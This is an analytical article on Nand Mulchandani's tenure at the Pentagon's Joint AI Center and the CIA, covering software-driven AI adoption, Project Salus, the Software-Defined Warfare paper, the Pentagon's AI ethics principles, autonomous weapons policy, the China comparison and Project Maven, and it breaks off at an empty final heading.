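# Nand Mulchandani on AI adoption and ethics in US defense and intelligence

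## Mulchandani's career and his view of AI adoption as a software problem

Nand Mulchandani is a software entrepreneur who spent six years as a senior technology official in the US government. From 2019 to 2022 he was chief technology officer of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Pentagon created in 2018 to speed the military's adoption of AI, and he served as its acting director for four months in 2020. He then became the first chief technology officer of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). In interviews, speeches and papers from those years, he argued that the US military's trouble with AI is mostly a software problem. In his view, many useful algorithms already exist, but the military is bad at buying, installing and updating them.

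Mulchandani came to government from industry. He started as a compiler architect at Sun Microsystems, a maker of networked computers, where he worked on programs that translate code into machine instructions. According to Stanford University's Hoover Institution, which made him a visiting fellow for 2025–26, he later cofounded Oblix, Determina and ScaleXtreme. Oracle, VMware and Citrix bought them, respectively. He also held a senior post at OpenDNS, which Cisco acquired. Some biographies also call him a cofounder of OpenDNS, but Hoover's does not.

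Mulchandani became acting director of the JAIC on 2 June 2020, according to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which absorbed the JAIC in 2022. He returned to being chief technology officer on 1 October 2020, when Lt. Gen. Michael Groen took over, and left the JAIC in March 2022. The CIA swore him in on 21 June 2022 and his last day there was 21 June 2025, as FedScoop's *Nand Mulchandani steps down as CTO of the CIA* reported.

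He still advises the CIA and has joined the board of Second Front Systems, a defense software firm. IC News' *2F adds former CIA CTO Nand Mulchandani to board* quotes his hope of building the "secure, tech backbone our government demands". As a director of the firm, he has an interest in the adoption he recommends. Most of the statements below predate that appointment, but he made them as an official describing his own programmes, so they also warrant care.

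### What he meant by adoption

In Army Sustainment's *Sustainment Transformation*, an interview from late 2021, Mulchandani put the JAIC's early staff at about 150 people inside an organisation of two million. He told Tadjdeh (2020), in *Q&A with Joint AI Center Chief Technology Officer*, that Congress had given the founders hardly any guidance beyond "go figure it out". He concluded that such a small office had to look for leverage, meaning work it could do once and many others could reuse.

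The U.S. Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Community Growing, Transitioning* (2020) reports on a press briefing that September, where Mulchandani said AI is "just tech" and the Pentagon had to get good at "acquiring, deploying and operating software at scale". Acquiring software means writing a contract that a small AI company can accept, deploying it means getting it past the security reviews and onto the network or aircraft where people will use it, and operating it means keeping it working afterwards.

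Adopting AI is different from inventing it, and Mulchandani told Tadjdeh that the JAIC was not a research organisation. It also differs from buying a finished weapon, because a model needs new data and retraining for as long as anyone uses it. Mulchandani said in Breaking Defense's *JAIC Wants AI ‘Victory Gardens’ Across DoD* (2020) that an AI algorithm is never "done". He expected separate AI offices to disappear in time, for the same reason that there is no Department of Electricity.

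Mulchandani himself acknowledged an important exception. He told Tadjdeh that predictive maintenance and ordinary image recognition were mature technologies, while full-motion video was still unsolved and algorithms in some areas remained "very brittle". Good contracts and fast deployment cannot fix a model that does not work, so his claim applied in 2020 to part of military AI, and more to maintenance and logistics than to the combat uses towards which the JAIC was then turning.

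### The methods

The main shared infrastructure was the Joint Common Foundation, a cloud platform for building AI. A programmer in a military unit who wants to train a model needs computing power, data, software tools and permission to run the result on a defense network. Without a common platform, each team has to obtain these separately. The Foundation offered a secure virtual workspace with code libraries, commercial and open-source tools, and a place to share data and models. In August 2020 the JAIC (2020) announced a task order to the consulting firm Deloitte, worth an estimated $106 million over four years, to integrate and run the platform. The JAIC aimed to have it fully operating on unclassified data within a year.

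The Foundation's progress is hard to establish. In the Army Sustainment interview, Mulchandani said that all the services were developing on the platform and called this a huge accomplishment, but he didn't say how many users it had or how many models had reached the field. The JAIC ceased to exist as an independent office in June 2022, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon’s New Lead Data And AI Office Reaches Full Operational Capability*. The CDAO's list of news runs to July 2024, and the Foundation appears in no headline after the Deloitte award. This is weak evidence of what happened to the platform, since the new office may have closed it, renamed it or merged it into something else.

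Mulchandani borrowed from venture capital in choosing projects. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s AI Shop Takes A Venture Capital Approach to Funding Tech* (2020) describes the procedure. When a part of the military asked for help, the JAIC sent a "mission team" to find out what data might be relevant. A product manager then turned the customer's needs into features. A vendor received perhaps half a million dollars to clean a sample of the data and see whether an algorithm did anything useful with it, and had to prove the solution on that sample before getting the rest. The customer had to plan how the product would continue outside the JAIC, for instance as a regular budgeted programme.

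Mulchandani warned against admiring Silicon Valley too much. Investors there also fund "a lot of junk", he said, and many of the companies fail. A few very large successes cover a venture fund's losses on the failures. The JAIC owned no shares and could not recover its losses that way, so it mainly adopted venture capital's habit of paying in stages and stopping early.

He called the other half of the plan "victory gardens", after the vegetable plots that civilians planted in wartime. He told reporters in September 2020 that each programme or service would tend its own "little data garden" and that there would be no "gigantic Fort Knox of data". The U.S. Department of Defense reported that he wanted staff to ask questions about their own work, including whether it could benefit from automation and whether it was rich in data. Breaking Defense described the JAIC as the garden shop in this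 metaphor. Besides the Foundation, the JAIC was to offer a contracting portal called Tradewind and ready-made contracts for preparing data, building models and testing them. The target was to award contracts within 30 to 90 days of a formal request for proposals.

AI tools that different groups develop separately may not work together. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) described how separate development efforts had made it harder for military systems to exchange data. More recent events have favoured centralisation. *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that the Air Force closed its own chatbot at the end of 2025 to make way for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's central platform for generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content on request). The CDAO says that over 1.6 million personnel used GenAI.mil in its first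 six months. But a chatbot is easier to centralise than a model that predicts the failure of one type of helicopter engine, which still depends on the records of the people who maintain that engine.

Much of the work on that engine model, one of the JAIC's early products, was data preparation. The JAIC built the model with the 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment. The data sat on hard drives, and staff had to download it from each one. On other maintenance projects the records were handwritten and inconsistent, so the JAIC first wrote an algorithm to make sense of them. Mulchandani told Army Sustainment that building the predictive model was "the less difficult part". Munoz's *JAIC shifts focus to data management tools, infrastructure* reported that by early 2021 the JAIC was moving from warfighting projects to data infrastructure and tools for everyone else. Mulchandani told Tadjdeh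 that the engine model was in the field and that mechanics had found parts about to fail where it predicted trouble. He did not say how often it raised a false alarm or missed a failure.

### Project Salus

The JAIC's best-documented product from these years is Project Salus, a system for predicting supply shortages during the COVID-19 pandemic. The National Guard and US Northern Command, the military headquarters for North America, used it while supporting the federal emergency response. In earlier disasters, Guard units had gone into stores to count goods such as bottled water, according to FedScoop's *JAIC’s new Project Salus links up supply-chain data in fight against coronavirus*.

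Salus replaced the counting with data from retailers, commercial data aggregators and government. The data first covered masks, ventilators and other medical supplies, as ExecutiveGov's *JAIC Unveils AI-Based Supply Chain Forecast Tech* reported. The mapping company Esri says the number of Medicare beneficiaries in the project's database grew from 5 million in April 2020 to 20 million in July 2021. The system used the data to forecast infection hotspots and shortages. Users could look at the whole country, a ZIP code or in some cases a single store, according to iHLS's *US DoD Has New Logistical Prediction Tool*. The forecasts appeared in the situation displays that the Guard and Northern Command already used, so nobody had to learn a new system.

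Salus was developed quickly by Pentagon standards, but accounts of how long it took vary because they count to different milestones. Work began in late March 2020. Mulchandani told VentureBeat's *The Pentagon’s Joint AI Center wants to be like Silicon Valley* (2020) that the military saw a first version after seven or eight days and found it half-baked, which he considered normal for a first version. A JAIC spokesman told FedScoop that going from concept to fielded prototype took two weeks. VentureBeat counted two months to a working prototype, by which time Salus had 40 models.

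It is unclear whether Salus helped. FedScoop reported that wider use would follow a thorough assessment of the prototype's performance, and Esri, a vendor, says that the military used a weekly dashboard of cases and risk among Medicare patients in its pandemic work. Neither account compares a forecast with what happened afterward or identifies a shipment that was redirected because of one. When Mulchandani called the project "a huge win", he was referring to how quickly the JAIC had delivered code to its customers. Salus is good evidence that a Pentagon office could build software in weeks during an emergency, but it provides little evidence of the software's quality.

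### "Software-Defined Warfare"

By September 2020 Mulchandani was applying the same thinking to combat. He said in Breaking Defense's *Making War A Software Problem* (2020) that programmers can rewrite code much faster than anyone can upgrade a ship, so the side that relies on software can change its tactics faster. He developed the argument with Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force lieutenant general who had been the JAIC's first director. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published their paper, *Software-Defined Warfare*, in September 2022. The paper had no direct sponsor, according to CSIS's page for it.

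In *Software-Defined Warfare*, Mulchandani and Shanahan (2022) begin with the "kill chain", the sequence in which a force gathers information, makes sense of it, decides, acts and checks the result. In the command centers they had visited, staff did much of this by telephone and other manual means. These methods are workable for following a few ships and aircraft in peacetime, but Mulchandani and Shanahan doubt that they would work in a war with hundreds or thousands of moving objects. They want every step and every transfer of data to run in software, with commanders still making the decisions.

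Their model is the data center. Companies once bought a bigger mainframe whenever they ran out of capacity. Later they learned to spread the work over many cheap, interchangeable computers under central control software, and to replace broken machines instead of repairing them. They compare an aircraft carrier to a mainframe because the only way to add capacity is to buy another one, and losing it disables the whole group of ships around it. They contrast a $10 million missile with a carrier that costs upward of $10 billion. This leaves out the carrier's defenses, which they admit are very strong. But even if only one missile in a hundred got through, each hit would cost the attacker about $1 billion, so the attacker could land several hits for less than the price of the carrier.

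The paper has nine such concepts, and several concern weapons the military already owns. Engineers can wrap an old system in an application programming interface (API), a documented set of commands that other programs can use to query or direct it. Even an interface that only reported supplies would be useful, since planning software could then account for them. New equipment should be "stateless", keeping no data or settings of its own, so that crews can load fresh software onto whichever machine is working and recover quickly from a cyberattack. This matters more with AI, because a model trained on the muddy fields of Eastern Europe may need replacing before the same drone flies over the South China Sea. The authors also want the Pentagon to own the interfaces between systems, so that no vendor can block access to its data.

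The analogy is weakest on communications, because central control needs a connection and enemies can jam or cut it. Mulchandani and Shanahan propose letting each drone fly, plan some of its route and track objects by itself while higher-level software coordinates the group. A swarm that lost its link would then keep flying but lose the coordination that the central software was mainly meant to provide. They also concede that internet companies do not typically have to worry about someone physically destroying their data centers, and that most of the firms that succeeded with these methods started without old systems. In *Software-defined warfare*, an article about the paper, Shanahan and Mulchandani (2022) call the paper a framework and say that hardware is "as important as ever".

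The argument has proved a good description of where the Pentagon was heading. An article in War on the Rocks places the 2022 paper in a line of thought it considers "fully embedded" in current programmes, including the effort to connect sensors and weapons across all the services. It is less clear how much the paper contributed, since it credits others, including the former deputy defense secretary Bob Work, with having called for autonomous systems and AI years earlier.

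### Hardware, budgets and law

One objection is that Mulchandani mistook the main obstacle to AI adoption. Few people disputed that adoption was the problem. CNAS's *Institutional Roadblocks to the Defense Department's Adoption of AI* (2020) quotes the Defense Innovation Board, a federal advisory committee, as saying that the Pentagon has an "innovation adoption problem". The disagreement is about how much the Pentagon can gain from better software practice while its budgets, contracts and physical equipment stay as they are.

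There is little independent evidence on this. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, 2020) draws on a review of the Pentagon's AI investments and on historical case studies. RAND, a federally funded research organisation, conducted the research, and the JAIC sponsored it. It assessed the whole department's general readiness rather than whether a given product worked. Mulchandani's interviews are more useful here because he describes the obstacles quite freely.

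In October 2020 the government was running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds it until Congress passes a full budget. Mulchandani told Tadjdeh that the JAIC had planned for this and was not in crisis, because it had paid for many existing projects in advance. But it would have to delay larger new projects, mostly in joint warfighting, the area he most wanted to expand. Paying in stages works only if money for the next stage is available when the first stage succeeds. The JAIC also had no authority to sign contracts yet and relied on other agencies to do it.

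The evidence on legal obstacles is more mixed. Salus went through legal review while the team was still building it, and the prototype still reached its users, so a review need not stop a fast project when everyone wants it to succeed. Data ownership is a harder problem. Mulchandani told Army Sustainment that in some cases the Army did not own the maintenance data its AI needed, and that the Pentagon was trying to address this early in the purchase of new systems. Good engineering cannot give the Army data rights that it did not buy for equipment already in service.

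He could fairly reply that acquiring was the first verb in his definition, so the software problem already included contracts and budgets. Later reformers have also treated it that way. *Atlantic Council Commission on Software-Defined Warfare* (McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin, 2025) recommends removing all restrictions on software funding, rewriting how the Pentagon sets software requirements and modernising its testing. The fact that these changes were still being recommended in March 2025 suggests that the rules had changed much less than the language used to discuss them.

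Mulchandani has the weakest answer to the objection that AI adoption also depends on hardware. He told Breaking Defense in 2020 that change at the Pentagon takes so long "because you have to impact physical systems", and that Silicon Valley had stopped working on hardware. Software can find the nearest available missile, but it cannot replenish the supply. The 2022 paper calls for a "massive number" of cheap, disposable machines, which would require factories as much as programmers. In September 2026 CNAS published a report by Philip Sheers and Stacie Pettyjohn on drones, missiles and what its title calls the US munitions shortage.

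## Warfighting AI, the Pentagon's ethics principles and human control

The JAIC's early products mostly predicted problems such as engine failures or mask shortages. At his first Pentagon press conference, on 8 July 2020, Mulchandani said the office was now giving "special focus" to joint warfighting (combat operations involving more than one armed service), according to SDQuebec's *Pentagon AI center shifts focus to joint war-fighting operations*. Defense Daily's *DoD’s Acting AI Director Details Refined Business Model, Priorities For ‘JAIC 2.0’* reported that he presented this as a second phase, "JAIC 2.0", which would apply lessons from lower-risk projects to battlefield and cyber tools.

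Mulchandani said that joint warfighting was receiving more money that year than all the JAIC's other missions combined, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Gains ‘Overwhelming Support’ From Tech Firms* (2020). In June the JAIC had awarded the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton a multi-year contract to support the work. The contract was worth up to $800 million, several times the JAIC's annual budget, but the JAIC had not committed to spend that much.

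Joint warfighting was one of six mission areas Mulchandani listed that day, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The others were warfighter health, business process transformation, threat reduction and protection, joint logistics (which included predictive maintenance) and joint information warfare. Information warfare was the newest and also covered cyber operations. Mulchandani saw "huge potential" for AI in offensive cyber work and mentioned finding weaknesses in networks, but declined to give examples, according to VentureBeat's report on the same press conference, *The Pentagon's AI director talks killer robots, facial recognition, and China*.

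The warfighting tools were meant to feed into Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to connect sensors and forces across all the services. For example, a Navy radar might find a target, and software would send the data to an Army battery that could fire on it.

Mulchandani called a JAIC project that was going into testing "tactical edge AI". The tactical edge is where troops are operating, as opposed to a headquarters or a data center. He likened the project to a flagship product for joint warfighting and said it would involve full human control. VentureBeat described it as one of the JAIC's first lethal AI projects.

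"Cognitive assistance" meant software that helps a person handle information but leaves the decision to them. The JAIC was developing a Fire Support Cognitive Assistant with an Army program office and the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab. Mulchandani said that someone coordinating artillery and air support may be watching 10 to 15 chat windows at once. The assistant used natural language processing, or AI for ordinary writing and speech, to condense the messages and highlight the most important ones. He gave few details of the flagship product, so it is unclear whether the assistant was the same project.

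### The five principles

Defense Secretary Mark Esper had adopted the Pentagon's AI ethics principles that February. The Defense Innovation Board spent 15 months developing them, and they apply both in and outside combat, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020). Fortune's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) says they cover, for example, software that scans aerial images for targets. The last column below shows what each principle would require of such software.

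| Principle | The Pentagon's commitment | What it would require of the image-scanning software |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI | A commander answers for a strike on a misidentified building and cannot blame the software |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Testers check whether the software mistakes civilians for fighters more often in some populations, and developers correct it |
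| Traceable | Relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and can audit its methods and data sources | Investigators can find out which images trained the model and why it flagged the building |
| Reliable | Each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life | Software that passed its tests on vehicles in daylight needs new tests before a unit uses it on people at night |
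| Governable | Systems can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch off those that misbehave | If the software starts marking ambulances as missile launchers, the unit can notice and shut it down |

The principles' wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Two of them depend largely on the word "appropriate", and the equitable principle commits the department to taking steps but not to achieving a particular result. None of the five sets a maximum error rate.

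Mulchandani was more specific about training data at a VentureBeat conference on 17 July 2020. He said the JAIC had to be able to field a single system worldwide, but a given set of training data might not represent the world's terrain or its people's faces, according to a report carried by USINDOPACOM, the US military command for the Indo-Pacific. A model trained only on images of tanks in deserts may have learned to detect dark shapes on sand, and can then fail in a forest despite doing well on its original tests. This problem concerns the "reliable" principle as much as the "equitable" one.

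In 2020, Mulchandani preferred to use more diverse data so that one system could work anywhere. Two years later, in *Software-Defined Warfare*, he and Shanahan instead described loading a different model onto the same drone when it moved to a new region. Each model would then need to work in only one region, but someone would have to notice when the old model was no longer suitable.

### Mulchandani's argument

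Reporters at both the July and the September 2020 briefings asked about autonomous weapons. Mulchandani's answers amount to the following argument:

1. The JAIC applies the ethics principles from acquisition and development through to testing and evaluation.
2. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, governs any autonomy in weapons.
3. Many JAIC products will go into weapons, but none of them was then going to be an autonomous weapon.
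4. So the turn to warfighting is consistent with the principles.

Mulchandani also thought the public's worry about killer robots was misplaced. In July he called the killer robot "such an outer edge case" and said that neither the hardware nor the algorithms were close to making one possible.

Some evidence supports his claim about the principles. The JAIC was already writing them into contracts, including the $800 million one, and it had an ethics team under a professional ethicist, as Breaking Defense reported. But the principles were not legally binding at the time, and JAIC's *A Closer Look* describes the JAIC as the focal point for coordinating their implementation. The office that built the products and pressed for faster adoption was therefore also in charge of putting the principles into practice. A contract clause may let the Pentagon hold a supplier to the principles, but it doesn't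 help an outsider who thinks the Pentagon is breaking them.

The directive governs autonomy in weapons, but it is more permissive than Mulchandani's use of it suggests. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It bans nothing outright, and an autonomous weapon that passed its review process would comply. When the Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, department official Michael Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, wrote that the directive's core had not changed, so Horowitz's description should also hold for the 2012 version Mulchandani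 cited.

His claim about the JAIC's own products is plausible, at least for July 2020, and he limited it to "right now". In September he went further, saying that no lethal autonomous weapon systems were "being deployed or fielded", according to Nextgov's *How the Pentagon’s JAIC Says It’s Prioritizing Ethics In Its AI-Driven Pursuits* (2020). If he meant the whole US military, he was wrong under the usual definition of such a system, which is a weapon that can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated it. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot missiles can all do this under defined conditions and have been in service for decades. Horowitz says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early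 1980s.

Mulchandani may have been thinking only of weapons that use modern AI. He said at the same briefing that many battlefield systems look like AI because they are autonomous in some form, but few use it. The distinction is reasonable, but the directive is about autonomy, whatever technology produces it. The confusion has lasted, and Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

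Even if every premise is true, the conclusion needs more support than the claim about autonomous weapons can give it. A tool can stay outside that category and still be biased, badly tested or impossible to audit. The Fire Support Cognitive Assistant is a good example. Suppose that one of the 15 chat windows contains a message that a friendly patrol has moved, and the software leaves it out of its summary. A person still orders the artillery to fire, but on the basis of a picture that the software has made incomplete. (A tired officer watching 15 windows would miss messages as well, so the useful comparison is between the error rates with and without the assistant.)

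The JAIC was also working on tools more closely tied to the use of weapons. Col. Brad Boyd, its director of joint warfighting, told the September briefing about Agile Condor, a pod for the MQ-9 Reaper drone. The Reaper depends on a link to a ground station. If the link failed, a drone with the pod could keep watching the same targets by itself until the operators reconnected. The pod would track targets but not engage them, so it would not make the drone an autonomous weapon. But the operators would have to trust that the target on the screen was the same one they had been watching before the link failed.

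### Approving a target in ten seconds

A tool could go a step further and propose targets for an operator to approve or reject. Even a modest error rate could then lead to many mistaken strikes if the operator worked quickly. To use invented numbers, an operator who spends ten seconds on each target would review 360 an hour. If 5% of the proposals were wrong, the operator would see 18 mistakes an hour, and catching half of them would still leave nine strikes on the wrong place.

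This tool would be consistent with Mulchandani's claim about autonomous weapons, because a person selects every target. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, and a weapon that takes its targets from this tool would probably be one. Whether ten seconds allows an "appropriate" level of judgment depends on the target. It may be plenty when the target is a missile flying towards a ship on the open sea, but it is hardly enough for a house in a city, where the operator would need to know who is inside and has only the tool's image and label to judge from.

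The ethics principles are more demanding here. Under the responsible principle, the operator and the commander remain answerable for the strike. The traceable principle would require them to understand the basis for the tool's recommendation, and the reliable principle would require tests under the conditions in which people use it, including the ten seconds. The tool could be consistent with the principles, but only if somebody had done that work. Having "a human sitting in front of a screen", as Mulchandani put it in July 2020, would not be enough.

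A possible real case is a missile strike in the 2026 war with Iran that hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, mostly young girls, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. They cite the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who argues that the Maven Smart System, a targeting program that grew out of Project Maven, picked the school based on outdated information. The site was no longer part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. In Baker's view, people failed to update a database, and others had built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal.

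Adm. Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the region, has said that humans make the final decisions on strikes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*. His account and Baker's can both be true. Baker's is one scholar's argument, not an official finding. The strike came long after Mulchandani left the JAIC, so it isn't evidence about the JAIC's products, but it does illustrate how a decision aid could contribute to a disaster while a person stays in charge.

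To address this, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes changing the definition so that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets counts as a weapon system in its own right. Weapons rules would then cover such tools, though someone would still have to decide how much human judgment is appropriate for them.

### Testers and allies

Jane Pinelis, the JAIC's chief of test, evaluation and assessment, gave the best reply to these objections. She told the September briefing that her group worked with the services' own test agencies and with the Pentagon's policy office. If a project came close to falling under Directive 3000.09, she said, people in that network would "raise their hand". Others were ready to "red team" a system, which means attacking it to find its weaknesses. Mulchandani added that every service and combatant command had a representative on a senior steering group that discussed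 these questions.

This answers part of the complaint about enforcement, since the services' testers did not work for the JAIC, though they all worked for the Pentagon. In Nextgov's account, Pinelis described who would raise an objection but not whether it could stop a product.

Testing could in principle settle whether operators who approve targets in ten seconds catch the wrong ones. Testers would have operators use the tool at a realistic pace, include some targets that the testers know are wrong, and count how many of those the operators approve. The result would be far better evidence than an assurance that a human is in the loop. Neither Pinelis nor Mulchandani offered such a result for the warfighting products, which is understandable for tools still in development.

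Mulchandani's other reply was that the Pentagon would be open with its allies. On 15 and 16 September 2020 the JAIC hosted the first AI Partnership for Defense, a forum of 13 nations (JAIC, 2020). The guests were Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Israel, Japan, Norway, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They spent the two days discussing ethical principles and how to build them into AI development. The organisers hoped to move on to sharing data, joint development and systems that work together.

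Allies that may have to fight alongside American systems have a reason to ask hard questions about them, but the JAIC's announcement describes a forum for dialogue and sharing policy ideas, with no inspections or penalties. The more practical benefit it offered was probably data. In October, Mulchandani said that international partnerships were key to using global datasets, according to *JAIC’s Nand Mulchandani on Global AI Partnerships, Ethical Framework Dev’t* (Rivers, 2020). In July he had described the problem of models that work only where their training data came from, and images from a dozen other countries would help with it.

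### The rules in late 2026

It is unclear how much force the five principles still have. The Pentagon's web page announcing them now carries a notice that it belongs to a historical collection and may be out of date. The page about the September 2020 briefing has the same notice, so the notice seems to be a label for old news rather than a sign that the Pentagon has withdrawn the principles.

President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June 2026, uses different vocabulary from the Pentagon's ethics principles. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), AI systems in the field are to be "robust, steerable, controllable", with clear accountability through the chain of command. This language overlaps with the reliable, governable and responsible principles but has no counterpart to the equitable one. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads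 the memorandum, which replaced a Biden-era one, as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, accuses the memorandum of paying lip service to constitutional rights.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The last confirmed version is from 2023. It does not contain specific testing protocols for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said that the military is developing procedures that would allow different levels of autonomy depending on the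 risk, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would write the directive's review process and its standard of human judgment into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, interrupt it and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind each target it selected. The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses. These rules would address several of the objections to Mulchandani's argument, because they would be binding and would give investigators records to examine. But none of the requirements that the Arms Control Association lists sets a minimum time for a human to look at a target.

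The bill relies heavily on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress in late October to include strong rules in the final bill.

Meanwhile the Pentagon is reorganising around drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as its start date, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The memo describes the command's mission as building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. Despite the command's name, a person can fly an unmanned aircraft by remote control,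 so the size of the fleet alone will not be enough to determine how many of its weapons choose their own targets.

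## The comparison with China and the role of technology companies

At his Pentagon briefings in July and September 2020, Mulchandani disputed a popular view that China was about to overtake the United States in AI. *The US, China and the AI arms race* (DeNisco Rayome, 2020), published on the day of the July briefing, described "dramatic headlines" to that effect.

Mulchandani said that AI is many technologies, so it is hard to call one country ahead in all of them. The Washington Times (2020) quoted him as saying that leadership in military AI is "application specific". He granted that China led in applications an authoritarian state wants, such as facial recognition to control the population and text analysis to censor the internet. But he thought that American companies gave the United States a lead in the breadth and sophistication of the AI that matters in war, and that the Pentagon had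 access to their products. He saw the open question as how quickly the military could adopt the technology. Breaking Defense's *China Is Not Ahead Of US On AI* quotes him as saying that the Pentagon was "absorbing and wielding" AI rather than building it from scratch.

Judging AI one application at a time is sensible, but it makes Mulchandani's conclusion harder to reach. To show that the United States led in military AI, he would have had to compare the two countries' military applications one by one. In July he offered the JAIC's own work as evidence, but in September some of its products were still prototypes or in testing, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. Much of what he knew about Chinese systems was probably secret.

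### Surveillance technology in war

Mulchandani told reporters in July that the US military could build surveillance systems like China's, but that the Constitution and privacy laws protected Americans' data. He also said that tools for state repression did not count as progress, which is a fair moral judgment, although such tools can still help an army.

China's two strong areas overlapped with what the Pentagon was trying to build. Facial recognition is a kind of image recognition, which Project Maven used to find objects in drone footage. Censorship software analyses text, as did the JAIC's Fire Support Cognitive Assistant. According to Breaking Defense, Mulchandani said that object recognition was not yet ready for large-scale use. China may therefore have been strong in an area where the US military was struggling.

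The overlap is only partial. A street camera films a face from a few metres away, and the police may have an identity photo to match it with. A drone films the roof of a truck from far above, and the truck may be camouflaged. A model that is good at recognising one could be useless at recognising the other. But engineers, image labellers and computing power can move between the two kinds of work.

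The Pentagon saw civilian and military AI in China as connected. IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military* describes the Pentagon's worry that American companies' research partnerships in China could help the Chinese armed forces. China was also trying to bring its civilian and military industries closer together, a policy it calls military-civil fusion. A Chinese state think tank praised the American system as a model for this in a 2018 article, according to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated it.

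### Nineteen years of combat data

Col. Brad Boyd, the JAIC's head of joint warfighting, gave another reason for confidence at the September briefing, saying that the US military had the best datasets in the world after 19 years of continuous combat. He added that they were less useful than they could be because the military was constantly generating data without collecting or curating it.

To train a model to spot rocket launchers in drone video, engineers need many images in which someone has marked the launchers. If a unit deletes the video after each flight, there is nothing to mark, and if it stores the video without labels, someone has to watch it all first. Jane Pinelis, the JAIC's head of testing, said that China solved this by "brute force", with large numbers of people labelling data by hand, while the JAIC was working with universities and companies to automate the task. Automation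 is cheaper, but a model learns at least as well from labels that people have checked, so China's method could produce good military models if China had the right footage.

American footage from Afghanistan and Iraq also contains few Chinese warships, so it would be of limited use in training models for a war in the Pacific.

Boyd thought the decisive part of military AI would be the "unsexy stuff" of connecting systems and moving and curating data. Mulchandani joked that the JAIC sometimes became the "joint data and plumbing center". If they were right, the United States had to do this work to turn its better algorithms and greater combat experience into an advantage.

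### The comparison in late 2026

American companies still make the strongest AI models available to the public, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. But the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. Any military, including those of the US and China, can use such a model on its own computers without asking the developer. Chinese developers are at a disadvantage in chips because some still depend on American designs and the US government restricts their access to the most advanced ones.

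Military AI is much harder to compare, because a ranking of chatbots doesn't measure how well either country's targeting software works. A commercial lead of some months also helps a military only if it can deploy new models within that time. If approval takes a year, soldiers will be using a model that the other side's companies have already matched. Mulchandani's point about the speed of adoption has therefore held up better than his claim that the United States was ahead, which may well be true but can't be checked by outsiders.

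### Google and Project Maven

His argument also depended on American companies being willing to sell, and Google had recently shown that they might not be. Google was the Pentagon's partner on Project Maven, which began in 2017. Its leaders were initially keen, according to internal emails mentioned by IEEE Spectrum, but thousands of employees opposed the contract (VentureBeat, 2020). A former employee told the Center for Public Integrity that when colleagues heard about drones and machine learning, they quickly thought of targeted killing. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that management at first stood by the deal. Several employees resigned, and in June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

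Robert Work, the former deputy defense secretary, told The Intercept (2018) that he was "alarmed" and hoped other technology companies would not follow, and few did. More than a dozen large defense firms offered the Pentagon their services to take over the work, according to the Center for Public Integrity. According to a commentary on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre website, Microsoft is the largest subcontractor on one group of Maven awards, and Amazon is among the other companies involved. The Intercept (2019) reported that a Google executive wrote in a 2019 email that another technology company would take over Google's part.

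The Pentagon could also continue Project Maven after Google withdrew, without starting again. Google had built its Maven software on TensorFlow, a free, open-source library, so once the Pentagon had a working algorithm, it could keep refining it, as C4ISRNET (2018) explained.

### Mulchandani's account of the relationship

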